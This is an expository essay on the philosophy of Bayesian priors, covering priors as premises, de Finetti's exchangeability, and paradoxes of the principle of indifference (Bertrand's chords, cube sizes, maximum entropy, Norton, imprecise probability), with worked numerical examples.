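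In 2009 Berger, Bernardo and Sun made an averaged test of this kind part of their formal definition of a reference prior. The new theorem shows that a prior passing the test cannot be strongly inconsistent, which Berger, Bernardo and Sun had suggested only from examples. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié also disprove Berger, Bernardo and Sun's conjecture that the outcome does not depend on how one cuts the prior down to a proper one. They describe a weaker inconsistency that can remain even when a default prior passes the test, though it cannot occur under a proper prior.

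## Priors as assumptions, like the premises of an argument

Berger recommended default priors partly because readers can seldom check a personal one. Other Bayesians think it is a mistake to demand that a prior be justified. A logician can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but nobody expects logic to provide the premises. On this view, a prior is a premise expressed as a probability, and probability theory need not provide it either.

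In *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007) agree with de Finetti on nearly everything, including that people choose their starting probabilities. They differ only in thinking this is "not such a big deal", because people also choose the axioms of formal logic. They add that logic perhaps leaves less room for disagreement, since a statement can only be true or false, while a probability can be any number from 0 to 1.

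In an earlier paper, *'Plausibilities of plausibilities'*, Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2006) consider the statement "This hat is brown". A person can check it by looking at the hat, provided that she is not dreaming or hallucinating. To check that she isn't, she needs another statement, and sooner or later she reaches one that she simply assumes. They conclude that subjectivity is as present in logic as in probability, and equally uninteresting in both.

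The comparison is older than the work of Porta Mana and his colleagues. Jeffreys called probability theory "impersonal in the same sense as in ordinary logic", meaning that people who start from the same place and follow the rules get the same answers. Porta Mana and his colleagues take the starting place to be the probabilities people assign, and admit that this reinterprets him. Jeffreys also looked for rules to fix the prior, so he hoped for more agreement than they do. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, similarly described probability as "the logic (rather than the psychology) of degrees of belief".

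If they are right, Anna and Clara have reasoned correctly from different premises, and probability theory has nothing more to say about their disagreement.

### A logic of consistency

Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000) works out the comparison in most detail. It starts from David Hume's argument, which de Finetti later made too, that past observations alone justify no conclusion about the future. Howson agrees, and says the missing assumption is a prior. Logic can show what follows from a prior but cannot justify it.

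He thinks a system of rules is a logic if it deals with relations between statements, applies to any subject, and has a notion of consistency that formal rules capture exactly. In ordinary logic, a person's verdicts are consistent if she can extend them to every other statement without calling anything both true and false. Suppose she accepts "it will rain" and "if it rains, the match is off", but rejects "the match is off". She cannot extend her verdicts in this way, because the two statements she accepts imply the one she rejects.

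Howson treats betting prices like the premises of an argument. Suppose a person gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.7, and both together 0.2. Her probability for at least one of them would have to be 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1, but a ticket that pays $1 can't have a fair price above $1. If she gives both together 0.4 instead, her probability for at least one is 0.9, which is possible. Howson proves that a person can extend her prices to all other statements exactly when those prices obey the probability rules.

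His proof assumes that a combination of fair bets is itself fair, and someone who denies this can also deny that the probabilities of exclusive events add. Howson applies the assumption to infinitely many bets at once, which gives a stronger addition rule. Under the stronger rule, nobody can give every ticket in an infinite lottery the same probability, because the total would be zero or infinite. De Finetti called that rule unjustified and even untenable. People who regard probability as a logic can therefore disagree about its rules as well as about priors.

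In Howson's version, the rules of probability are complete, so any further rule for choosing priors, such as indifference or maximum entropy, goes beyond logic. He was relieved not to have to recommend one. Van Horn derived numerical probabilities from requirements modelled on logic, but a person first had to decide what to put in the premise.

Howson also applies the comparison to conditionalization, where he departs from most Bayesians. Suppose someone accepts "if Smith wins the election, I will eat my hat" only because she is sure that Smith will lose. When she learns that Smith has won, she gives up the conditional, so she doesn't have to eat her hat. Similarly, Howson says, a person who learns E must adopt her old P(H | E) as her new probability for H only if learning E has not changed that conditional probability.

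In one of Howson's examples, a person knows that she may soon take a drug that will make her doubt who she is. Today she is certain of her name, even on the supposition that she will doubt it tomorrow. If she takes the drug and notices the doubt, she has learned exactly what she supposed, but she cannot conditionalize on it, since she would have to be certain and doubtful at once. Howson concludes that Lewis's betting argument compares prices from different times, and that a person who changes her mind between them is not inconsistent. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the logic considerably, because if a person may change her conditional probabilities whenever evidence arrives, the rules alone do not tell her how to respond to it.

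In *A Logic of Induction*, Howson (1997) answers the complaint that such a theory permits almost anything. Someone could consistently doubt that a bomb brought down Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, despite overwhelming evidence. Howson admits that his theory cannot show that this person is irrational. He thinks correct reasoning from bizarre premises is a different kind of fault, which people would more often call madness. He also thinks it is unclear whether Einstein was irrational in refusing to accept that chance is fundamental in physics, although the evidence strongly suggested it. But Einstein had reasons that other physicists could discuss, so the example makes Howson's concession look smaller than it is.

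### Who tossed the coin?

A person might hope to justify her prior by analysing the situation further. Porta Mana and colleagues give an example in which someone wants a probability for heads on a coin tossed out of sight, and knows that one of four people tossed it.

| Possible tosser | What she knows about the tosser | Probability of heads if this person tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Cecily | A magician who always produces heads | 1 |
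| Gwendolen | Has no special skill | 1/2 |
| Jack | Nothing at all | 1/2 |
| Algernon | Would have swapped in a double-headed coin | 1 |

Each row is what they call a circumstance. If she thinks the four equally likely, her probability of heads is the average of the right-hand column, 3/4. If she then learns that the coin landed heads, her probabilities for Cecily and Algernon each rise from 1/4 to 1/3, and those for Gwendolen and Jack each fall to 1/6.

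The analysis replaces one vague question with four easier ones and suggests what to find out next. But the answer of 3/4 depends on the equal weights, which the three researchers assume only to make the example concrete. If she gives Cecily and Algernon 0.05 each and the other two 0.45 each, her probability of heads is 0.55. She could analyse the weights too, for instance by asking who was standing nearest the coin, but then she would need probabilities for that. Porta Mana and his colleagues say that a person can go on to "circumstances of circumstances", which is useful in some problems and pointless in others. She could also divide the problem differently, for example by where the coin's centre of mass lies. The researchers were looking for an analysis, not the ultimate one, and every analysis leaves some probabilities unanalysed.

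The data cannot test some of those probabilities. If the same person keeps tossing, no number of heads will change how likely Cecily is relative to Algernon, because both make heads certain. Someone has to look at the coin to tell them apart.

The example also gives a plain meaning to a prior for the coin's bias. She can group Cecily and Algernon, since heads has the same probability whichever of them tossed the coin, and label the group 1. She can label Gwendolen and Jack 1/2. The labels behave exactly like θ in Bayes' theorem, and her prior for θ is her opinion about who tossed the coin. She doesn't need a probability of a probability, or de Finetti's long run of tosses.

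It also explains why some opinions are firmer than others. Jaynes said he would give a probability of 1/2 both to heads on a carefully examined penny and to life having once existed on Mars. Five tails in a row would not change his mind about the penny, but one new fact could completely change his mind about Mars. Nearly all the circumstances he thought possible for the penny gave heads a probability of 1/2, whereas those he thought possible for Mars gave very different probabilities that averaged 1/2.

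### The grounds of exchangeability

De Finetti's representation theorem starts from a person's judgement that a series of tosses is exchangeable. De Finetti knew that people have reasons for this judgement, for example that the same coin is used each time. But he held that the similarity between tosses matters only through its influence on a person's probabilities, so the mathematics need not represent it separately. Porta Mana and colleagues object that those reasons are often what scientists most want to study.

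Their alternative is to put the reasons into the calculation. They assume that exactly one circumstance on a list holds, and that it holds for every toss. They also assume that it gives each toss the same probability of heads, and that anyone who knew it would learn nothing about one toss from the others. Exchangeability follows from these assumptions. For example, suppose that Jack is known to be as unskilled as Gwendolen and that the same person makes every toss. Head-head-tail then has probability 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/16, and so do the other two orders of two heads and a tail.

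Exchangeability would fail if Cecily and Gwendolen took turns and each was equally likely to have started. Head-tail-head would then have probability 1/4, because it happens half the time if Cecily starts. Head-head-tail would have probability 1/8, and can happen only if Gwendolen starts. The two sequences have the same number of heads but different probabilities, so a person who knew about the turns would no longer ignore the order.

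Porta Mana and his colleagues add that their method works for a coin tossed only three times. De Finetti's formula needs an infinite series of tosses, and they dislike having to imagine nearly all of them.

Their best argument is an experiment by the physicists Rouyer and Menon, who measured the velocities of small particles driven by an outside force. If the particles bounced without losing energy, and a few other conditions held, the velocities would follow a bell curve, whose logarithm falls with the square of the velocity. In the experiment, the logarithm fell with the velocity raised to a power of about 1.5. Someone who merely judges the measurements exchangeable can use this result only to predict the next velocity. If she also has a list of circumstances, she can use it to judge explanations. The result makes the bell curve extremely improbable, while a theory based on energy loss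 and uneven density predicts almost the observed pattern. Rouyer and Menon then tested that theory and ruled it out too, so physicists had to look for other circumstances.

De Finetti could accept all of this. Assuming that "the same" circumstance holds at every toss is still a judgement that the tosses are alike, and Porta Mana and his colleagues say that each person must decide whether to make it. They show that de Finetti left out something useful, but they don't claim that their method is more objective than his, since both start from probabilities "given without further analysis".

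### How far the comparison goes

A premise is either true or false, but de Finetti would say that it makes no sense to ask whether a prior is true. If someone assumes that a coin has two heads, a single tail proves her wrong. If she gives heads a probability of 3/4, or any other probability strictly between 0 and 1, neither result proves her wrong. A long run of poor scores counts against a forecaster, but it never contradicts her probabilities, because she may have been unlucky.

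Logic textbooks also distinguish valid arguments, in which the conclusion follows from the premises, from sound ones, which are valid and have true premises. (Howson uses "sound" for a correct inference whatever its premises.) Bayes' theorem guarantees only the equivalent of validity. Suppose two people see the hidden coin land heads. One started with a probability of 1/2 that Cecily or Algernon had played a trick, and now has a probability of 2/3. The other started with 1/100 and now has about 1/50. Both conclusions follow from their premises, but that doesn't help anyone find out whether there was a trick.

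Mathematicians deal with a disputed axiom by proving what follows if it is true. A statistician can do the same by publishing posteriors for several priors. De Finetti approved of this, saying that a prior could express the statistician's own opinion, somebody else's, or a sample of different opinions, as long as she explained which it was and why. But a reader who accepts none of the priors has no reason to accept any of the posteriors.

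The comparison also fails to show that priors need no support from outside probability theory, which matters more for the dispute over objectivity. It shows only that the theory is not defective for failing to supply them. Logic does not justify the premise that all men are mortal, but a very long record of deaths does, and people seldom accept a premise about the world just because logic leaves them free to do so. Jaynes and de Finetti could both accept everything that Porta Mana and his colleagues say about logic. Jaynes could still maintain that a person's information justifies her prior, as the record of deaths justifies the premise about mortality, while de Finetti could deny that information is ever enough to do so.

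The hat example does not remove this difference. People may have to assume that they are awake, but nearly everyone does, and they can then settle the colour of the hat by looking. Anna and Clara share all such assumptions and still disagree about the coin, and no observation can settle whose prior was better.

If a prior is an assumption, a person can also adopt it for the sake of argument without believing it. Porta Mana and colleagues include "working hypotheses" among the things on which a probability may depend. This view describes many statisticians better than de Finetti's account does, because they use priors that they would not bet on. But the posterior then gives only the probabilities that someone who believed the assumption would hold, and a person who does not believe it has no reason to bet on the result.

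### Are some probabilities more basic than others?

De Finetti quoted Lindley's remark that "no probabilities are any more basic than any others", whereas calling priors premises suggests that they are basic and that a person's other probabilities are calculated from them. The example of the four tossers illustrates Lindley's point. So far the calculation has started from a probability of 1/2 for a trick, 1 for heads if there was a trick, and 1/2 for heads if there was not. These give a probability of 3/4 for heads, 2/3 for a trick after a head, and 0 for a trick after a tail.

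Someone could just as well start from those last three numbers. Her prior for a trick is then 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0, or 1/2, and she can calculate the other two numbers in the same way. Both sets describe the same opinion. Similarly, given the rest of Euclid's system, one can assume his parallel postulate and prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, or assume the second statement and prove the first. The comparison with axioms therefore supports Lindley, because whether a statement is an axiom depends on how the theory is presented.

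In a passage that Porta Mana and his colleagues quote, de Finetti compared the choice to estimating the area of a rectangular field. A person may estimate the area directly, estimate the two sides and multiply them, or do both and compare the results. Neither method is more correct in principle, and she should use whichever she can apply more reliably.

Good's device of asking how many successes in a row would bring a person to even odds puts this into practice. Suppose a man claims to foresee every toss of a fair coin. Each correct prediction has a probability of 1 if he can and 1/2 if he is guessing, so it doubles the odds in his favour. An answer of twenty therefore means prior odds of 1 to 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the person had first said one in a billion, she would need about thirty successes, so her two answers disagree. The rules of probability require her to change one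 of them, but they don't determine which.

The method depends on other probabilities. If the man claims to be right only nine times in ten, each success multiplies the odds by 1.8, and an answer of twenty means a prior of about one in 130,000. The method also leaves out cheating. Suppose she gives foresight a probability of one in a million and gives one in a thousand to a trick that never fails. Then no number of successes can raise her probability of foresight above about one in a thousand, because the trick explains them equally well. Most people who say "twenty" have probably not considered this, and after twenty successes many would suspect a trick.

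Imagined results can also show that a whole type of prior is wrong for someone. In *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, Porta Mana (2009) compared what he would expect of a die after various results with several priors, including the family given by Carnap's rule for six faces. After six sixes in six throws, he liked values of λ between about 30 and 300, which give another six a probability between 0.31 and 0.18. After twelve sixes in twelve throws, the same values give 0.40 to 0.20. He found them unreasonable and preferred a λ just above 6, which gives about 0.7.

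No single λ fits both judgements. Porta Mana's first reactions were, he said, almost instinctive, and he then looked for the knowledge behind them. He thought it very hard to make a normally numbered die that strongly favours one face, but easy to make one with the same number on several faces. His real prior therefore had two parts, and no member of Carnap's family has that form. A simple two-part prior has a similar effect: someone who thinks that one die in a million has a six on every face, and that the rest are fair, gives another six a probability of 0.20 after six sixes and is almost certain of one after twelve. Porta Mana found his prior by working backwards from his predictions, which would make little sense if the prior had to come first.

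This fits de Finetti's view that a prior is only an earlier opinion, not the basis for a person's other opinions. A person who checks her opinions against one another will often improve them, as Porta Mana did, but two people who do this can still end up with different opinions. Anna could examine every prediction that follows from her flat prior and accept them all, and Clara could do the same with her own prior. An objective Bayesian who wants to fix priors by a rule also has to explain why the rule should apply to a person's opinion about θ, when that person could equally well begin with her probability of ten heads in a row.

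## Whether ignorance picks out one prior

An objective Bayesian would like to start from a person who knows nothing relevant. If her ignorance fixes a prior, that prior doesn't depend on opinion, and she can update it by Bayes' theorem as she learns more. De Finetti denied that ignorance fixes a prior, and the simplest argument supporting his view uses a cube.

### A cube of unknown size

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and someone who knows nothing else wants the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a metre. If she spreads her probability evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a side of at most half a metre means a face area of at most a quarter of a square metre and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre. Spreading her probability evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4, and over the possible volumes 1/8. The philosopher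 Bas van Fraassen made a version of this example famous.

She cannot accept all three answers, because an opponent could then make a Dutch book against her. She has to choose among lengths, areas and volumes, but nothing she knows helps her choose.

Jaynes's prior for a scale, proportional to 1/σ, seems to help because it has the same form for lengths, areas and volumes. But its integral near zero is infinite, so she must also decide how small a cube can be. The answer is 0.90 if the smallest side is one millimetre and 0.95 if it is a thousandth of a millimetre.

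In his 1951 paper, de Finetti wrote that a uniform prior is an opinion as specific as any other, so a person without an opinion does not hold it, just as someone who has not heard today's temperature does not therefore believe that it is zero degrees. Zero degrees is also a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, and similarly, a prior that is uniform over lengths is not uniform over the corresponding volumes. He was answering the British statistician Maurice Kendall, who thought that people nearly always have some prior knowledge, but that equal probabilities are the only possible rule when they have none. De Finetti granted that symmetry arguments are interesting and may reasonably lead someone to adopt a particular prior, but he thought that person was choosing an opinion that ignorance did not oblige them to choose.

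The temperature comparison is a good answer to Kendall but a weaker one to Jaynes, who thought a careful look at what a person does not know can show which quantity she should spread her probability over.

### Chords of a circle

Jaynes tested this idea on a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Bertrand gave three answers for the probability that a randomly drawn chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

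- **1/3.** Fix one end of the chord and treat all its directions alike. A triangle with a corner at that point divides the possible directions into three equal parts, and the chord is longer than the side only in the middle part.
- **1/2.** Treat all distances between the chord and the centre alike. The chord is longer than the side if it passes within half a radius of the centre.
- **1/4.** Treat all points inside the circle alike as the chord's midpoint. The midpoints of the longer chords fill a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

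Bertrand concluded that the question is badly posed. Jaynes (1973) disagreed in *The Well-Posed Problem*. He imagined someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. He argued that if the problem has a definite answer, a small change in the circle's size or position must leave that answer the same, because the problem specifies neither.

He first considered the circle's size. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle around the same centre. For one rule to hold for both circles, the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within a fraction t of the radius from the centre must be t raised to some power q. With t = 1/2, this gives 1/2 if q is 1 and 1/4 if q is 2. This requirement rules out the answer 1/3, because directions that are evenly spread for one circle are not evenly spread for a smaller one. Then he slid the circle a short distance across the floor.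 The same straw now makes a different chord, with a different midpoint, and the rule stays the same only if q is 1, which makes the answer 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, threw broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The 128 straws that crossed it formed chords whose lengths matched his prediction. He explained that if the straws followed any other rule, the results would differ between circles in slightly different places, and someone who can barely hit the circle isn't skilled enough to produce that difference.

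Jaynes's answer is right for straws, which Bertrand did not mention. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel sees two possible ways out of the paradox, either splitting the question into several precise ones or arguing, as Jaynes did, that it was precise all along. He thinks neither has succeeded, and objects that Jaynes changed the problem by choosing one physical way of producing chords.

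Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives the other two answers from the same symmetries. In one procedure, someone throws darts instead, each with a straw attached, and turns the straw until the dart marks the middle of a chord. If the circle slides, the dart stays where it is and marks the middle of a new chord. The symmetry now requires the darts to be spread evenly over the floor, and the answer is 1/4. In another procedure, a person spins a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circumference, walks there, and spins it again to choose the chord's direction. The circle's size and position don't affect either angle, but she could have been facing any way before each spin, so all angles must be equally likely, and the answer is 1/3.

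In an experiment, Drory also stood a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall, 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.34. Jaynes had expected unskilled throws to produce his own answer, but Drory's result was close to 1/3 even though the drops took no skill.

A defender of Jaynes can point out that Drory had to find the circle before dropping his stick, while where a straw lands does not depend on where the circle is. That difference is real, but only someone who knows how the chord was produced can use it. Drory himself thinks the method is valuable once someone has specified the procedure, because the symmetries then lead to the right distribution even when it is hard to see which cases are equally probable. Used this way, the method derives a probability from knowledge of a procedure,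 and someone without that knowledge still has three answers.

### Three recoveries

Any unknown success rate, such as the bias of a coin, raises the same difficulty. Suppose a doctor gives a new treatment to three patients and all three recover. Statisticians have proposed at least three priors for someone ignorant of the recovery rate. Bayes and Laplace suggested the uniform prior, and Jeffreys suggested the one given by his rule. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the third, which Jaynes later derived from his imagined population in total confusion.

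| Prior | Imaginary patients that it adds | Probability that the next patient recovers | Probability that the next ten all recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One recovery, one failure | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Jeffreys | Half a recovery, half a failure | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Haldane | None | 1 | 1 |

Haldane's figures are limiting values, because after three recoveries and no failures his posterior still has an infinite total and so strictly gives no probabilities. Nearly all its weight is close to a recovery rate of one.

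There is some case for each prior as a description of ignorance. On Jaynes's view the doctor should use the uniform prior and say 0.8, because she knows that treatments sometimes fail. But she probably knows much more than that about treatments, and if she leaves the rest out, her "ignorance" partly reflects her choice of what knowledge to count.

### One cube on two scales

In 1979 the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld argued that priors from invariance rules can conflict with conditionalization. In his example, a person can measure a hollow cube by filling it with liquid and weighing the liquid, or by cutting a thin rod to the length of its side and weighing the rod. In both cases the scale's errors follow a bell curve with a constant spread.

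The liquid's weight is proportional to the volume, so Jeffreys's rule gives her a flat prior over volumes. The rod's weight is proportional to the length, so the rule gives her a flat prior over lengths. For a cube from the factory, her probability that its side is at most half a metre is therefore 1/8 if she is about to use the liquid and 1/2 if she is about to use the rod, even though picking up the rod has taught her nothing about the cube.

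The conflict arises when she uses both. Under conditionalization, her posterior after one weighing is her prior for the other, and the order makes no difference. But the rule gives her a flat prior over volumes if she begins with the liquid and a flat prior over lengths if she begins with the rod, so the same two readings lead to different posteriors. With precise scales these nearly agree, but with very crude ones they differ almost as much as 1/8 and 1/2 do. If she applies the rule to both weighings together, she gets a third prior. When the scales have equal errors, with each weight expressed as a fraction of the weight for the largest cube, that prior gives a probability of 0.34.

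Someone who regards default priors as tools for particular experiments can accept this and advise her to fix one prior for the whole investigation. She would then have to know at the outset every measurement she will ever make. Jaynes could avoid this problem by basing the prior on what she knows about the cube rather than on the scale. But she would then again have to decide whether to treat lengths, volumes or something else alike.

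### What a die's average would teach

Maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalization in a similar way, as Kenneth Friedman and the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony pointed out in 1971. Their example was a physical system with several energy levels, but a die shows the same problem. Someone who knows only that the die has six faces gives each face a probability of 1/6. If she later learns that its average roll is 5, maximum entropy gives faces one, two and three the probabilities 0.021, 0.039 and 0.072.

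She does not yet know which average she will hear. If she has a probability for each possible average, the probability rules require her present 1/6 for a face to equal the sum of the probabilities she would give that face after hearing each average, weighted by how probable she thinks that average is. Maximum-entropy probabilities change by a constant factor from each face to the next, so the probabilities of faces one and three add up to more than twice the probability of face two (for an average of 5, 0.093 against 0.077), unless the average is 3.5, when the two amounts are equal. They are also equal for her now, because she gives every face 1/6. That would be impossible if she gave any weight to averages other than 3.5. So a person who is supposed to know nothing about the die must be certain that its average is 3.5.

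Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that the result is evidence of consistency, because the formula gives 3.5, which is the expected value if the faces are equally probable. Others also defended Jaynes. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, and Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, maintained the criticism. Tribus and Motroni are right about the expected value, but someone who suspects that a die is loaded and does not know which way can expect 3.5 without being certain of it.

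A better Jaynesian reply is that "the expected value is 5" describes a person's probabilities and is not an event in the world, so she has no probability for it and the weighted sum makes no sense. This stops the argument, but it also means that she cannot discover the expected value by rolling the die. She can discover the average of some actual rolls, but that is an event, and she can already use Bayes' theorem to respond to it.

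The American philosopher Brian Skyrms drew a similar distinction in 1987. He thought maximum entropy was inadequate as a rule for revising opinions on new evidence, but reasonable as a rule for supposing, which means asking what the chances would be if some constraint held.

### Fifteen problems with dice

Porta Mana compared the results of the two methods in the 2009 paper in which he worked out his own opinion of dice. He imagined a person who knows only the average of some throws. The average was 6, 5 or 3.5, and the number of throws was 1, 2, 6, 12 or very large, which makes fifteen problems. In each, he calculated the probabilities for one of the averaged throws and for a new throw of the same die. He used maximum entropy, and also Bayes' theorem with three kinds of exchangeable prior. The first assigns probability 1 to the die being fair, the second comes from Carnap's family, and he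 designed the third to imitate maximum entropy when there are many throws.

Maximum entropy takes no account of the number of throws, and with few of them it does badly.

| What she knows | What she asks | Maximum entropy | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One throw averaged 5 | Was that throw a five? | 0.255 | 1 |
| Two throws averaged 5 | Was the first of them a one, two or three? | 0.132 | 0 |
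| One throw averaged 6 | Will a new throw be a six? | 1 | 0.286 (Carnap's λ = 6) |
| Six throws averaged 6 | Will a new throw be a six? | 1 | 0.583 (λ = 6) or 0.306 (λ = 30) |

The errors about past throws are mistakes in arithmetic. Two throws that average 5 add up to ten, so neither can be below four. Maximum entropy also gives every face 1/6 when the reported average of a single throw is 3.5, which is impossible because no face has that value. Porta Mana admits that what counts as a reasonable prediction for a new throw is partly a matter of taste, but few people would be certain of another six after seeing one. Even after twelve throws, he found the predictions for a new throw too extreme.

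With a very large number of throws he found maximum entropy reasonable, and his third prior agreed with it exactly, for old and new throws alike. Other priors give different answers. If a great many throws average 5, maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 0.48, while Carnap's rule gives it 0.57 if λ is large but still far smaller than the number of throws. Someone certain that the die is fair still gives a six a probability of 1/6 on a new throw. Maximum entropy therefore matches Bayes' theorem for people who start from one particular family of priors. As Porta Mana says, anyone with reason to start from Carnap's family will disagree with maximum entropy however many throws she sees.

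Defenders of maximum entropy can answer that she gave it too little information. If two throws add up to ten, she should include the fact that ones, twos and threes are impossible. Porta Mana thinks this may be fair, but he had not noticed that fact himself until Bayes' theorem gave those faces a probability of zero and he went back to count the outcomes. A method that works out the consequences of the evidence for her is more useful than one that requires her to do so first. He adds that this does not reduce the practical value of maximum entropy, which has a vast range of successful applications.

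### Ignorance without a probability

De Finetti and Jaynes both assumed that a person's state of mind about the cube is a probability, but disagreed about whether she can choose it freely. Norton rejects this assumption in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008). He thinks the principle of indifference is nearly a platitude, since a person with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it. In his view, the paradoxes arise because people also insist that her equal beliefs obey the rules of probability.

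His case relies on examples in which the rival descriptions are symmetrical, so nobody can claim that one is more natural. A glass contains a mixture of water and wine, and all we know is that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2, so swapping water and wine doesn't change what we know. We can divide either range into three equal parts, from 1/2 to 1, from 1 to 3/2 and from 3/2 to 2, and give each part a probability of 1/3. If we use the ratio of water to wine, the probability that there is no more water than wine is 1/3. If we use the ratio of wine to water, it is 2/3, because the same mixtures fill two of the three parts.

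Jaynes had suggested in 1973 that an earlier version of this puzzle may have no solution because it leaves too much open for any prior to satisfy all the invariances at once. Norton proves that this can happen even in a very simple case. Suppose we know only that a quantity x is between 0 and 1. If we describe it by 1 − x instead, the problem looks the same, so the prior must give x an even chance of being below 0.5. Describing it by 1 − √(2x − x²) also gives a number between 0 and 1, and doing so twice brings back x. This description swaps the numbers below 0.293 with those above, so the prior must also give x an even chance of being below 0.293. The range between 0.293 and 0.5 must then have probability zero. Norton gives infinitely many such descriptions, and together they leave no probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

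A defender of Jaynes may say that nobody would describe a quantity in that odd way. But if she has grounds to prefer 1 − x, she is not completely ignorant of x, and the argument is about complete ignorance.

Norton proposes that a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of belief, which he calls I, to every statement that could be either true or false. If she knows nothing about A, he argues, she should believe A and its denial equally. She should also never believe a statement less than one that entails it. A entails "A or B", so she believes A no more than "A or B". She believes "A or B" exactly as much as its denial, "neither A nor B", which entails "not A". So she believes "A or B" no more than "not A", and therefore no more than A. She must then believe A and "A or B" equally. Probabilities cannot behave this way when there are several exclusive possibilities, because the probability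 of "A or B" is then the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

Norton's *Why Not Bayes* gives an example of what he thinks goes wrong when ignorance is represented by a probability. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. Only one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so if all are about equally probable, the probability of there being nothing is zero. Norton thinks that nobody can get such a strong conclusion from no evidence, and that it comes entirely from forcing a probability on ignorance. He accepts probabilities when facts support them, such as the known output of a factory's machines.

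His criticism of ignorance priors is strong, but his replacement gives a person little help. Under it, someone ignorant of the side's length believes "the side is at most half a metre" and "the side is at most 0.9 metres" to the same degree, I. Yet she would surely rather have a ticket on the longer limit, because it wins whenever the other does and sometimes when the other loses. De Finetti would add that she will find she has an opinion as soon as she has to name a price for either ticket.

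### Sets of probabilities

A less drastic proposal, called imprecise probability, lets a person hold a set of priors. Anna might accept every prior she cannot rule out and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. The statistician Peter Walley represented complete ignorance by a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 for every statement that could be true or false. The cube then causes no trouble, because 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 all lie within that range. Norton accepts this pair of numbers as equivalent to his I.

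In terms of bets, the lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket, and the upper probability is the least she would sell it for. De Finetti required the two prices to be the same. If the prices can differ, someone with no settled opinion can decline to bet, but if her range runs from 0 to 1, she will decline every bet priced between nothing and the full prize.

She will also learn nothing if her set contains every prior. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the set includes priors that give the next head every probability from 0 to 1, so her range hasn't narrowed. To learn, she has to leave some priors out. Walley later proposed fixing λ in Carnap's formula and allowing every possible starting probability for the outcome. With λ = 2, the doctor's range starts at 0 to 1 and narrows to 3/5 to 1 after three recoveries in three patients. The answers from the uniform, Jeffreys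 and Haldane priors all lie inside this narrower range. After 30 recoveries in 30 patients, the range is 0.94 to 1.

This is an attractive way to report how little we can learn from three patients, but it does not make λ objective. After three recoveries, the range would be 3/4 to 1 with λ = 1, and 0.23 to 1 with λ = 10. The doctor still has to make a choice, now of a set of priors instead of a single one. Norton objects more generally that each extension of probability theory will meet new cases it does not fit, and that sets of probabilities only simulate a different kind of reasoning. That should not worry someone who wants the method for medical trials and does not claim that it works everywhere.

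### From chances to indifference

A last attempt to defend the principle of indifference starts from the Principal Principle, which many subjectivists accept if they believe in chances. James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson argued in 2017 that anyone who accepts it must also accept a form of indifference. If they are right, a person who wants her beliefs to follow known chances cannot freely choose her prior when she knows nothing.

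Suppose that a bent coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, and that a person has no idea whether a certain house has a cellar. The argument needs two judgements about what she could learn without changing her 0.3 for heads:

1. She could learn that the house has a cellar.
2. She could learn that the coin lands heads if and only if the house has a cellar, since she has no evidence about the cellar.

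Let c be her probability for the cellar. By the judgement about the cellar alone, her probability for heads and a cellar is 0.3c, and her probability for tails and no cellar is 0.7(1 − c). If she learns that heads and the cellar go together, only these two cases remain, and her probability for heads becomes

0.3c / [0.3c + 0.7(1 − c)]

Given the judgement about the link, this must still be 0.3, so c must be 1/2. Replacing 0.3 with any other chance strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same result.

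The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that the argument depends on Lewis's exception for evidence that bears on the outcome in some other way. He described a plausible account of such evidence on which the two judgements are false. He also argued that we should not rely on the intuitions behind these judgements at all, because the same intuitions support closely related judgements that contradict them.

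Titelbaum and Casey Hart traced the fault to the common assumption that linking a coin to something unknown cannot teach a person anything about the coin. If the person gives the cellar a probability of 0.9 and then learns that heads and the cellar go together, her probability for heads should rise from 0.3 to 0.79, because a cellar is very probable and heads now comes with it. It should stay at 0.3 only if she already gave the cellar a probability of 1/2. The assumption is therefore safe only for people who already follow the principle of indifference, and a subjectivist has no reason to accept it.

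Even without this fault, the argument would not settle the question about the cube. It gives a probability of 1/2 to both "the side is at most half a metre" and "a face is at most half a square metre". The second statement means that the side is at most about 0.71 metres, so someone who accepted both answers would have to be certain, despite knowing nothing about the cube, that its side is not between 0.5 and 0.71 metres.

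## Whether evidence makes the prior unimportant

Suppose the stranger keeps tossing, and after 1,000 tosses the coin has landed heads 800 times. Anna now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.80, and Clara gives it 0.77. After eight heads in ten tosses, their probabilities were 0.75 and 0.53. Subjectivists have long answered their critics with cases like this one, arguing that if enough evidence brings people's probabilities close together, their different priors matter little.

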